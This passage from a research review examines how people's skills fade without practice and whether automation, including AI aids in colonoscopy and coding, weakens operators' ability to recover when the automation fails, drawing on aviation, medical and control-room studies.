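| 8–14 days | 1.52 (13) | 0.75 (9) |
| 15–28 days | 0.93 (19) | 0.66 (14) |
| 29–90 days | 0.65 (33) | 0.71 (67) |
| 91–180 days | 1.39 (7) | 0.18 (2) |
| 181–365 days | 1.03 (11) | 1.12 (6) |
| More than a year | 1.27 (3) | 2.51 (7) |

Arthur and colleagues also had three results from tests on the same day as training, which showed almost no loss. Tatel's text gives their figure for intervals over a year as 1.40, not 1.27. The difference matters little because the figure is based on only three results.

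Neither column rises steadily. People are unlikely to regain a skill by going longer without practice, so much of the variation must come from differences between the tasks and the people at each interval. The columns differ most clearly in the first week, when movement skills hardly declined. Tatel suspects that artificial memory tasks account for much of the early loss in the older analysis.

Tatel and his supervisor, Ackerman, published the full analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay*, in *Psychological Bulletin* in June 2025. It covers 1,344 results from 457 reports. They found that accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, while speed fell by 0.06, as did measures that combined the two. At those rates, people lose half their training gains after about 6.5 months for accuracy, 13 for speed and 11 for combined measures.

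The next table compares the two theoretical curves with the estimates in Tatel's dissertation. Each figure is the percentage of the original gain that people keep.

| Months without practice | Constant 10% loss | Power curve | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73 | 81 | 68 | 83 | 69 |
| 6 | 53 | 75 | 52 | 72 | 61 |
| 12 | 28 | 68 | 20 | 52 | 46 |
| 24 | 8 | 62 | 0 | 12 | 16 |

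Accuracy stays close to the constant-loss curve for six months and then drops below it. Speed starts near the power curve but ends near the constant-loss curve. We can't tell from these estimates which curve is right, because Tatel fitted straight lines. He also tried curved lines, which fitted speed and mixed measures no better. They fitted accuracy better, but he rejected them because they implied that people recover skill during a longer gap.

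Skill loss cannot follow a straight line indefinitely either, since people would eventually perform worse than before they trained. Tatel's main analysis also included few long retention intervals. Of the 493 intervals, nearly half were shorter than a week and only 14 were longer than a year.

The true losses may be larger than these estimates. In 378 of the 1,352 comparisons Tatel collected, people did better after the gap than before it. Most of those gaps lasted a week or less, so the second test may have served as extra practice. People can also relearn a task during the test itself. According to *Resolving problems with the skill retention literature* (2024), a definitive answer to how much skill survives disuse is still "elusive". An airline or power company would do better to test its own operators after gaps of several lengths than to trust either formula.

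### Why researchers disagree about which skills fade fastest

Reviews from the 1960s and 1980s agreed with Mengelkoch and his colleagues that people keep continuous skills better than procedures. Arthur and colleagues found the opposite, with average losses of 1.04 standard deviations for continuous tasks and 0.71 for tasks with a fixed sequence. They suggested this was because most of the continuous tasks in their data were also mental tasks. A later meta-analysis of workplace training, which Tatel reviews, again found smaller losses for continuous tasks (0.30 against 0.44). Tatel himself found a clear advantage for continuous tasks only on measures that combined speed and accuracy, and none on accuracy alone.

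He offers two explanations for the confusion. First, many real jobs combine both kinds of task. A surgeon, for example, follows a set order of steps but adjusts each movement to the tissue. Second, a continuous task gives people many chances to relearn within a single test. Someone who steers badly for ten seconds and well for the next fifty still gets a good average, but someone who forgets a step in a procedure may not get another chance at it. The older studies may therefore have overstated how well continuous skills last.

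Researchers also disagree about whether harder skills fade faster. Tatel found that people generally retained skill at complex tasks better than at simple ones. But *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo, Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 36 medical students trained for two days on nine keyhole-surgery tasks. Among those who returned after 11 weeks, performance had held up on easy tasks, such as grasping beads, but had deteriorated on knot-tying.

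Overlearning might explain both results. The students had the same two days for all the tasks, so they probably practised the easy ones well past the standard and the hard ones barely up to it. In Tatel's data, the complex tasks were more often real ones, for which people may train longer and try harder. A 1992 meta-analysis found that overlearning moderately improved retention. Arthur and colleagues found little effect, but 87% of the studies they analysed did not report enough to show how much people had overlearned.

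If this is right, the type of skill is not enough to predict which skills an operator will lose fastest. For a dispatcher, it may be whichever skill got the least time in training.

### Stitches after a year and compressions after four months

Two medical studies from 2026 show different parts of one skill fading at different rates. Schildt, Pohjola and colleagues (2026), in *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, retested 25 medical students who had taken an eight-hour course in stitching under magnification. The students used 12 stitches to close a slit in a silicone tube 6 millimetres wide. They did this before and after the course, a year later, and once more after a break of about five minutes.

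| Median result | After the course | A year later | Share of training gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 28.5 minutes | 34.1 minutes | 76% |
| Errors | 42 | 56 | 68% |
| Quality score (4 to 12) | 9 | 7 | 60% |

With only 25 students, the shares are rough, and the share for errors could plausibly lie between 25% and 92%. Most of the extra errors were dropped needles and threads. The students did not accidentally puncture the tube more often than before.

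On the immediate repeat, the students were as fast as they had been after the course, but their quality score was still typically a point lower, so a supervisor who judged their recovery by speed alone would have passed them too early. They also made a median of five more errors, although that difference could be due to chance.

The students had warmed up with six stitches before the earlier tests but not before the one at a year, so the researchers suggest that the repeat test may show more accurately how much skill had decayed. That is reasonable if the aim is to measure memory, but a surgeon called to an emergency may not get a warm-up.

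D'Argent, Vandenabeele and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Real-Time Feedback Device on the Quality of Chest Compressions*, tested 101 members of the public after a two-hour resuscitation course and again four months later. In the group with ordinary training, the share of compressions at the recommended rate of 100 to 120 a minute fell from 67% to 36%. In the group with a device that gave feedback on each compression, it fell from 73% to 54%.

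The average compression depth stayed at about 5 centimetres in both groups. People also got better at letting the chest rise fully between compressions, perhaps because they were pressing more slowly. Bainbridge expected both the size and the timing of people's actions to get worse, but here it was mostly the timing that did. Depth was already weak at the start, though, as the group with the device pressed to the recommended depth only 55% of the time straight after the course.

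The trial can't show that the device helped people remember, because the people who had it also used it during both tests and may have just followed its prompts. The researchers also lost about half of the people they recruited for the main trial, and those who came back may have been the more confident ones.

### Novices with short training and experts with thousands of hours

Most of this evidence comes from people who trained for a few hours or days. After eight hours of stitching practice, a student is still far from making the movements without thinking, whereas an airline captain with 10,000 hours of flying has long handled the controls that way. Schildt and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to experienced surgeons.

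Experts probably keep well-practised skills longer, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. De Andres Crespo and colleagues describe a study in which nine trainees had fallen back to their pre-training level in simulated keyhole surgery after 18 months, while ten senior consultants stayed steady. But the trainees had done no such surgery in the meantime, while the consultants had done it every day. The study therefore shows that practice maintains skill, but provides little evidence about how well experts retain skills they don't practise.

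In a fairer comparison from the same review, seven trainee and nine expert urologists did exercises on a robotic-surgery simulator before and after a six-week break. Accuracy fell across the whole group, but more among the trainees. Six weeks is short, however, and nobody has good measurements of experts before and after several years away.

Main and Anderson cite an American study of 62 physicians returning to practice. Only 15 (24%) were ready with little or no retraining, and those who had been away longer tended to do worse. This suggests that expertise can fade, but the assessors had no scores from before the physicians left, so some of the weaknesses may have already existed. Medicine had also changed while they were away.

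Expertise also seems to protect only what the expert has practised. In another study that de Andres Crespo and colleagues include, six consultant orthopaedic surgeons who specialised in the lower limb learned a shoulder repair on a simulator. They improved with repetition, but six months later they had kept no significant part of the improvement.

This matters for operators because their experience is uneven. A captain may have thousands of hours of ordinary flying but only twenty minutes of practice with a particular failure. The figures from novices probably overstate how quickly the captain's ordinary flying skills decay, but they may be a reasonable guide for the rare failure, where the captain is much closer to a medical student a year after the course.

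### When the first attempt is the emergency

High relearning savings mean that a short refresher may restore most of a skill, but they help less when someone has to perform without one. Tatel gives the example of resuscitation, where the first compressions and breaths may decide whether the patient lives. A rescuer who takes until the third minute to find the right rhythm may be too late.

Averaging test results over several attempts can hide this problem. Suppose an operator who has been away for a year succeeds 50% of the time on the first attempt and 95% of the time on each of the next nine. The average over the ten attempts is 90.5%, which looks safe, but in a real emergency the operator would have only the first attempt's 50% chance of success.

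A study of American navy medics by de Andres Crespo and colleagues avoided this difficulty by testing each medic only once after training, so nobody had practised on an earlier test. The 46 medics learned on a simulator to open a patient's airway through the front of the neck, a last resort when the patient cannot breathe. Of those who returned after six months, 32% still met the standard, compared with 14% of a separate group who returned after a year. The groups were small, but a patient in that condition has only minutes to live, so a medic who needs two or three tries doesn't help much.

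Quick relearning helps when the operator can first put the system in a safe state. A surgeon can warm up before a planned operation, and an engineer can rehearse a database repair on a copy while the faulty program is switched off. But a pilot whose autopilot disconnects in a storm must immediately fly with whatever skill is left.

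## Whether working with automation weakens skills

Unlike most people in experiments on skill decay, a pilot who supervises an autopilot still watches the instruments, checks some of the machine's decisions and sometimes lands by hand. That might be enough to maintain the skill, so the claim that automation weakens skills needs separate evidence.

Stated exactly, the claim is that people who work with automation recover less well unaided than they would have if they had done the work by hand, because they have practised less. For one person, the size of the effect is

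effect = unaided score after working with automation − unaided score the same person would have had after working by hand

Measuring automation's effect on skill requires knowing how an operator would have scored without it, which nobody can observe. Suppose a pilot scores 80 before a year with a new autopilot and 75 afterwards. If the score would have dropped to 77 anyway, perhaps because the airline cut its simulator training, the autopilot reduced the final score by 2 points. If a year of hand flying would have raised the score to 85, the autopilot reduced it by 10. Automation can also hold back a trainee whose score improves. A trainee who goes from 40 to 60 with automation, but would have reached 75 without it, is 15 points worse off, and nobody could detect that loss from the trainee's scores alone.

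The claim that people do worse without automation because they have practised less also needs evidence that lack of practice is the cause. People may also do badly because they trusted the machine too much or were not keeping track of what it was doing.

### Losing a skill, never having it, and learning it wrong

Deskilling is the decay of a skill in people who once had it and now leave the task to a machine. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a machine did the task from the start. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, also discusses "mis-skilling", in which a learner acquires a flawed skill that looks like real learning.

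A navigator who docked a ferry by hand for ten years may lose that skill after the ferry gets a self-docking system, while a colleague who joined later may never have learned it. If the system approaches too fast in a crosswind, a trainee who learns by watching it may do the same when docking by hand.

The deskilled navigator should relearn quickly, but the colleague needs a full course. The mis-skilled trainee is the hardest to spot, because the trainee docks confidently and a supervisor who treats the machine as the standard will see nothing wrong.

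### Sixteen airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for about five hours and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots had flown an average of 17,844 hours, 73% of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which follows the planned route by itself. All 16 said they had practised flying on basic instruments thoroughly in their early training. Only two still practised this sometimes, and none practised navigating without the computer.

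Pilots still flew fairly well by hand. On basic instruments during the arrival, they missed 15% of the speed targets by more than 10 knots and 10% of the altitude targets by more than 300 feet, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot. These differences could be due to chance.

Pilots flew worst by hand when some of the automation was still on. When they broke off a landing and climbed away, they missed 38% of their speed targets while following the flight director's steering bars, but only 6% without them. An automatic throttle was also controlling the engines when they used the bars, so these errors may come more from a confusing mix of manual and automatic control than from lost handling skill.

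Navigation went worse. Almost all the pilots could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. Their difficulty was keeping track of where they were and what came next:

- Four never started a descent that they had read aloud from the chart.
- Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the approach by two nautical miles or more.
- Three descended below the minimum altitude.
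- Six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach.

Only one of the 16 pilots made no navigation errors, although success rates on the individual kinds of task ranged from 56% to 100%. If errors on different tasks were independent, with those rates about 13% of pilots, or two of the 16, would make none.

Casner and colleagues then switched off the system that normally reports instrument failures and introduced three of them.

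| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left their assigned heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The pilots were good at detecting failures but much less good at responding in time. In the airspeed failure, which resembles the one on flight 447, 15 of the 16 followed the false readings until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had no more than two warnings, while the others had between 4 and 13.

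These figures cannot show whether automation weakened the pilots' skills, because the experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation and no scores from earlier in the pilots' careers. The airspeed failure left no reliable speed reading in the cockpit, and most pilots in any era might have struggled with it. The pilots also got no advice from the copilot, who carried out instructions but had orders not to point out problems.

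Pilots who said they sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the others in any of the three failures, which counts against lack of practice as the explanation. Casner and colleagues suggest that airlines may rehearse only a few familiar failures. This is plausible, but sixteen pilots are too few to test it.

### Where the pilots' minds were

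The researchers also wanted to know whether pilots could keep their skills by closely following what the automation did. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked each pilot whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally, or something else. Pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time when they flew by hand on basic instruments.

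Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, where 1 is perfect) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). These figures are rough because they come from 16 pilots. The true correlation could plausibly lie between 0.09 and 0.83 for navigation errors and between 0.42 and 0.91 for stall warnings.

Casner and colleagues think that pilots who stop paying attention to what the automation is doing lose the thinking skills it has taken over. But they measured mind-wandering and errors on the same day, while the supposed decay would have taken years. A pilot who had always been easily distracted would show the same pattern without having lost any skill.

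### Recent practice and precise flying

Two other simulator studies seem to contradict the finding that pilots keep their hand-flying skills. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues (2010) found that airline pilots' manual handling was related to how much they had flown recently. In *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), 126 pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent practice predicted their performance better than total flying hours or time since flight school, and long-haul pilots, who land much less often, did worse than short-haul pilots.

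The results differ partly because the teams measured different things. Casner and colleagues counted only errors large enough to matter operationally, while the other two teams measured how precisely pilots flew. If the standard deviation of a pilot's altitude doubles from 40 feet to 80, the pilot is half as precise but will still almost never stray by 300 feet. Casner and colleagues cite the 2010 study as evidence of "rustiness" and say that their own pilots showed some too. They found no link between recent practice and performance, but only two of their pilots practised without the aids, so they had little chance of finding one.

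Haslbeck and Hoermann chose their pilots at random, so the results don't come only from keen volunteers. But the pilots weren't randomly assigned to long-haul flying, and those who fly long-haul also fly different aircraft and differ in age and routine. Long flights, as well as the autopilot, limit their practice. The study is therefore good evidence for Bainbridge's premise that people keep skills by using them, but weaker evidence that automation caused these pilots' lack of practice.

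### The colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) is the study people cite most often as proof of deskilling by AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor looks. The study examined what happened to doctors' detection of adenomas on days when the software was off.

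Four Polish centres introduced the AI software in late 2021. After that, it turned on or off automatically depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and after its introduction, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre, when doctors were still getting used to the tool. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

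| Period | AI | Colonoscopies | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before introduction | Off | 795 | 28.4% |
| After introduction | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After introduction | On | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it appeared at all four centres. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

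The last row of the table is hard to explain by lost skill alone. Even with the software's help, the doctors found adenomas in fewer patients than they had without it a few months earlier. Either the doctors had become less watchful both with and without the software, or the patients had fewer adenomas.

The mix of patients may well have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 eligible examinations in the second period, against 795 in the first. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients examined without AI had come for the examination, so they could only partly correct for this. They also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, and busier doctors may have looked for less time.

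Chance could also explain part of the fall. The centre with the highest detection rate at the start, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 points. An unusually high rate often drops when it is measured again, even if nothing has changed. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a fall that chance alone could produce.

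Even if the fall is real, lack of practice is unlikely to explain it. The doctors did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, only 18% fewer than in the first, and the true reduction was probably smaller because the researchers left out some examinations. Doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to forget what an adenoma looks like after three months of slightly less practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that reliance on the software made doctors less motivated, focused and responsible when they worked without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was helping. Such an effect would be closer to complacency than to skill decay, and a reminder might correct it.

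In a letter with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors redirect their attention when a tool takes over part of a task, perhaps spending less effort on spotting growths and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. This could be sensible while the tool works, but it still leaves the doctor worse prepared when the tool is off. Replying in the same issue, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori said they had designed their study to generate hypotheses rather than to settle the matter.

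### Japan and Norway

Two later studies did not find the same decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one Japanese centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. They compared 2,356 colonoscopies that used AI with 2,356 similar ones that did not. Unaided detection did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving.

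An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed this as robust evidence against deskilling, but noted that the research team included developers of the software. It also described the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced doctors, which is misleading, since every doctor in that study was experienced. The Japanese doctors' improvement could have hidden some harm to their skills from using AI, because doctors tend to get better over three years anyway and the study had no group that never used AI.

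*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and found invasive cancers at more than twice the rate of doctors using it. If distraction is the cause, AI harms detection while it is on, which is a serious problem but not a loss of unaided skill. The researchers matched patients but did not randomise them, so the groups may also have differed in unrecorded ways.

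Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, came closer to testing what happens when automation is removed. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies before using AI, while using it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) at least 5 millimetres across.

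| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI than before it, but the experienced doctors' result is still compatible with a moderate true fall, from 28% to about 23%.

Timing also matters, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when they were measured, whereas the Norwegian ones had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after AI is removed. A brief dip might not show in their averages, because the experienced doctors did about 174 examinations each in the last phase. If their detection rate had dropped to 18% for the first 20 and then returned to 28.3%, the average would have been about 27%, which is what the study recorded. Such a dip may be tolerable for a hospital that plans to stop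 using AI permanently, but not for an operator taking over in an emergency.

### Learners who start with the machine

Never-skilling is easier to test, because researchers can start with beginners and assign them at random. Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. In a test afterwards without AI, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others. Those who asked the assistant to explain ideas did better than those who left the coding to it. But the engineers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

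Random assignment makes this the strongest causal evidence here, but it shows only that AI assistance can reduce what people learn in a short session. It doesn't show whether those people would catch up in their next month at work, or whether an expert who already knew the library would forget it.

Evidence from medicine is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later performed better than doctors who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could sway the comparison. The Norwegian beginners did no worse after AI than before, but well over a year passed between their first and last phases. Without a comparison group of beginners who never used AI, we can't tell how much they should have improved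 in that time.

Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation. Their confidence also stopped matching their accuracy. This shows how mis-skilling, or learning the machine's errors, might begin. The errors count as mis-skilling only if they persist when the students work without the AI.

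Supervising AI agents may combine these problems, since an experienced programmer may also use an agent to work in a language they never learned. Mitchell and colleagues argue that oversight "degrades the overseer". They cite evidence of overreliance and weaker critical thinking among AI users, but people can rely too much on AI because they trust it, without having lost any skill. To show that supervising agents erodes skill, researchers would have to test how well programmers find faults unaided, before and after a long period of supervising agents.

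### When a whole firm forgets

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues (2018) studied an accounting firm that stopped using software that had automated part of its bookkeeping. The firm discovered only after the software was gone that its accountants no longer knew how to do the work themselves. Frimpong cites the study to argue that an organisation that removes a system may be short of skilled staff, unwritten know-how and confidence in its own judgement.

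The firm's case shows that the problem exists outside cockpits and hospitals, but not how common it is, because researchers have little reason to study firms that drop their software without trouble.

A firm can also lose a skill without any of its employees forgetting anything. Suppose ten accountants know how to calculate the depreciation of machinery by hand, and two leave each year. If the firm replaces them with people who have only used the software, and departures fall equally on old and new staff, the expected number who know the method after five years is

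10 × 0.8^5 ≈ 3.3

Turnover alone removes two-thirds of the know-how, and individual deskilling would make the loss worse. A refresher course meant to revive old memories would help only the three people who remain.

### What each design can show

To measure deskilling in experienced people, a study needs their unaided scores from before they started using the automation and a similar group that kept working without it. The earlier scores show whether their skills have changed, and the comparison group shows whether those skills would have changed anyway.

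| Evidence | Unaided scores from before | Group without the automation | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | No | No | Good on which skills are weak now, poor on why |
| Ebbatson; Haslbeck and Hoermann | No | No, but pilots with more and less practice | Moderate that recent practice keeps flying precise |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Yes | No | Moderate that detection fell, weak that skill did |
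| Okumura and colleagues | Yes | No | Moderate against a large lasting decline |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Yes | No | Moderate against a large decline that outlasts AI |
| Shen and Tamkin | Not needed, as the library was new to everyone | Yes, at random | Strong for short-term learning, silent on decay |
| Rinta-Kahila and colleagues | No | No | Shows that a firm can lose know-how |

None of the studies of experienced people has both. The two colonoscopy projects that ran AI-assisted and unaided examinations side by side divided the patients between AI and no AI, and the same doctors examined both groups. This design works well for testing whether AI helps patients, but it can't test how AI affects doctors, because every doctor has used it.

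Few studies have tested deskilling directly, despite how confidently people discuss it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, reviewed the evidence from aviation and medicine and concluded that none of it isolates the effect of reduced practice on unaided performance. Bainbridge's argument still makes it reasonable to infer that reduced practice weakens unaided performance.

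### A trial that could settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign doctors to three groups for a year. One group would use AI in every colonoscopy, one would never use it, and one would use it in every colonoscopy but also practise regularly without it on recorded examinations.

All the doctors would look for adenomas without AI before the trial and again after 3, 6 and 12 months, using a new set of recordings each time. Experts would count the adenomas in each recording beforehand and make the sets equally difficult, so that a change in the patients could not affect the scores. The researchers would tell the doctors that nothing else would catch what they missed, which should reduce complacency. They would score the first few recordings separately to see how the doctors perform before they have had a chance to relearn.

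If the doctors who always used AI fell behind those who never did, but the group with extra practice kept up, lack of practice would be the likely cause. If both AI groups fell behind equally, AI would still be the cause, but perhaps because it had changed the doctors' viewing habits in ways the extra practice didn't correct. If everyone did equally well on the recordings but the AI groups found fewer adenomas when examining real patients without AI, the doctors in those groups would still be able to recognise adenomas but would be failing to use that ability, or would have lost some skill in handling the camera.

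A trial that measured detection in real patients would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of identifying a fall in the detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, it would need about 825 colonoscopies in each group if the results were independent. But results from the same doctor tend to be similar. If each doctor contributes 50 colonoscopies, and differences between doctors account for 3% of the variation, each group needs about 2,040 colonoscopies and 41 doctors. The Polish study had 19 doctors in total, and the Norwegian study had 13.

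Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work for one period with AI and for another without it. This design needs fewer doctors because each serves as their own comparison. But if a skill takes months to fade or recover, the first period will still affect the results of the second, so it is safer to compare separate groups of doctors.

Airlines could not run the same trial because none would have its pilots fly by hand across the Atlantic for a year. They could instead randomly assign some pilots to extra practice in hand flying and navigation, and test all of them on failures they had not rehearsed. Gan and Gan propose a less demanding study that would link records of people's work to repeated tests of their unaided performance. It could cover many more people and run for years, but the pilots who choose to fly by hand most often may already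 have been the best at it.

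## Whether better automation makes recovery worse

If working with automation weakens people's ability to recover from its failures, improving the automation might weaken that ability further. Better automation does more of the work and fails less often, so people practise less, have less reason to watch it, and handle its failures worse when they do occur.

This is a claim about each failure. A stronger claim, that better automation does more harm in total, doesn't follow from it, because there are also fewer failures to handle. The total depends on both:

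unrecovered failures = failures × (1 − share recovered)

| Invented system | Failures a year | Share recovered | Unrecovered failures a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old automation | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| New automation that fails once a year | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |
| New automation that fails three times a year | 3 | 50% | 1.5 |

Operators of both new systems are far worse at recovering from failures than operators of the old one. Yet one new system halves the yearly total, while the other raises it by half. A new system that failed twice a year would leave the total unchanged.

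In this example the share of failures that end badly rises fivefold, from 10% to 50%, so the total number of bad outcomes falls only if failures become more than five times rarer. Even if the operators lost all ability to recover, that share would rise only tenfold, to 100%. If operators who recover from 99.9% of failures lost that ability completely, failures would have to become a thousand times rarer to make up for it.

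The formula also gives every unrecovered failure the same weight. If the new automation runs a bigger plant, where each unrecovered failure does three times the damage, 0.5 such failures a year do as much harm as 1.5 did before.

The recovery rate can fall without operators getting worse at recovering. Suppose nine of the ten yearly failures are easy, with a 95% chance of recovery, and one is hard, with a 45% chance. Overall, operators recover from 90%. If engineers then eliminate the nine easy failures, the recovery rate drops to 45% with no change in the operators' skill. To find out whether better automation makes people worse at recovering, researchers have to give the same failure to people who have worked with different automation.

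### Doing more of the task

Most such experiments vary the degree of automation, which is how much of a task the machine does. The task is divided into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In a hospital, a machine might draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or deliver the drug through a pump. The degree rises when the machine takes on a later stage or does more within a stage, for example by acting unless someone objects instead of only suggesting an action. Degrees of automation can be ranked but not measured, and some systems can't be ranked against each other. For example, it is unclear whether a machine that only makes a full diagnosis is more or less automated than one that makes a rough diagnosis and suggests a treatment.

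In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) defend the idea that a higher degree of automation improves routine work but makes failures worse. They call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Most of them had tested it in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by people's results, then calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

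| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |

Return-to-manual performance is how well a person does a task by hand after the automation fails. It tended to fall as automation did more, but only five of the nine experiments found a decline.

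A rank correlation also doesn't measure how much worse people got, so the −0.34 can't go into the harm formula. One of the nine experiments shows how misleading a rank can be. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, 56 engineering students managed a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One group worked by hand throughout. A second had an aid that diagnosed faults, a third had one that also listed the right actions, and a fourth had one that carried out the actions once the student approved them. After three 40-minute blocks, the experimenters took the aids away.

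All three aided groups then diagnosed faults about as accurately as they had before they got the aids. The only decline was in controlling the system during a fault. Students whose aid had carried out the actions kept the oxygen level in range slightly less well than at the start, while the other two aided groups had improved. The researchers called this evidence weak. In the meta-analysis it counts as a correlation of −0.82 because one group came last and the other two tied. A gap ten times as large would have given the same correlation.

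The fourth group may have recovered less well because it missed out on practice. Its members watched their aid handle the faults, while the other two aided groups spent two hours handling the faults themselves and got better at it.

The 2014 team found a much stronger correlation with return-to-manual performance (−0.90) in six experiments that compared automation for analysing information with automation for choosing or carrying out actions. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay more aware of the situation, and they advised designers concerned about recovery to leave people some part in choosing and acting. It is reasonable for designers to be careful when automation goes beyond analysis to action, but the evidence is thin, because only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance and both came from one research group.

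Most of the 18 experiments used students and lasted only hours. That was long enough for participants to lose track of a process, as they did in Endsley and Kiris's navigation experiment, but hardly long enough to forget a skill. The meta-analysis therefore supports the part of the argument about attention much better than the part about practice.

### Do the results hold in a control room?

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that 14 of the 18 experiments used students. Only two of the other four, one with air traffic controllers and one with airline pilots, tested people on tasks close to their own jobs. Of the four, only the controller experiment measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no effect.

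The two researchers had spent years running experiments in realistic simulators of nuclear control rooms. In their slides *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, they reanalyse four of these:

- In 2009 the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had been out of the loop, and specialists examined 17 probable cases. They did not find the expected decline in performance.
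- In the first of two experiments on computerised procedures, in 2002, more automation made routine work more efficient. It had no effect on how people handled failures, on their awareness or on their workload.
- In the second, also from 2002, awareness was better with more automation. But the operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty, which the slides count as support for the lumberjack effect.
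- For an experiment from 1998, the researchers tried to calculate how automated each of six scenarios was from the number and duration of automatic actions. Depending on the formula, they could get almost any ranking.

The last result raises a different objection, that designers can't use a rule about what more automation does if nobody can say which of two plants is more automated. Several airlines ran into the same difficulty. They had taught pilots a fixed scale of automation levels, but dropped it because pilots switch the autopilot, automatic throttle and steering guidance on and off separately. Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept of degrees of automation is itself faulty, and they warn that designers who rely on it could build unsafe systems. In 2019 they concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

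Wickens and colleagues replied that the procedure experiment behind this conclusion had not tested the model. The computerised procedures never failed. A valve in the simulated plant did, and the operators dealt with it while their aid was working normally. Wickens and colleagues grant that a more automated aid might well help in that situation. They also objected that:

- the awareness test asked which readings were important, and an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open,
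- eight crews in each condition might have been too few to reveal a difference,
- nobody had measured routine performance,
- Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own reports of difficulty.

The first objection alone is enough to show that the experiment doesn't refute the lumberjack effect, because recovering from a broken valve with a good aid is a different task from recovering when the aid itself breaks. But the reply doesn't provide the missing evidence from professionals, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

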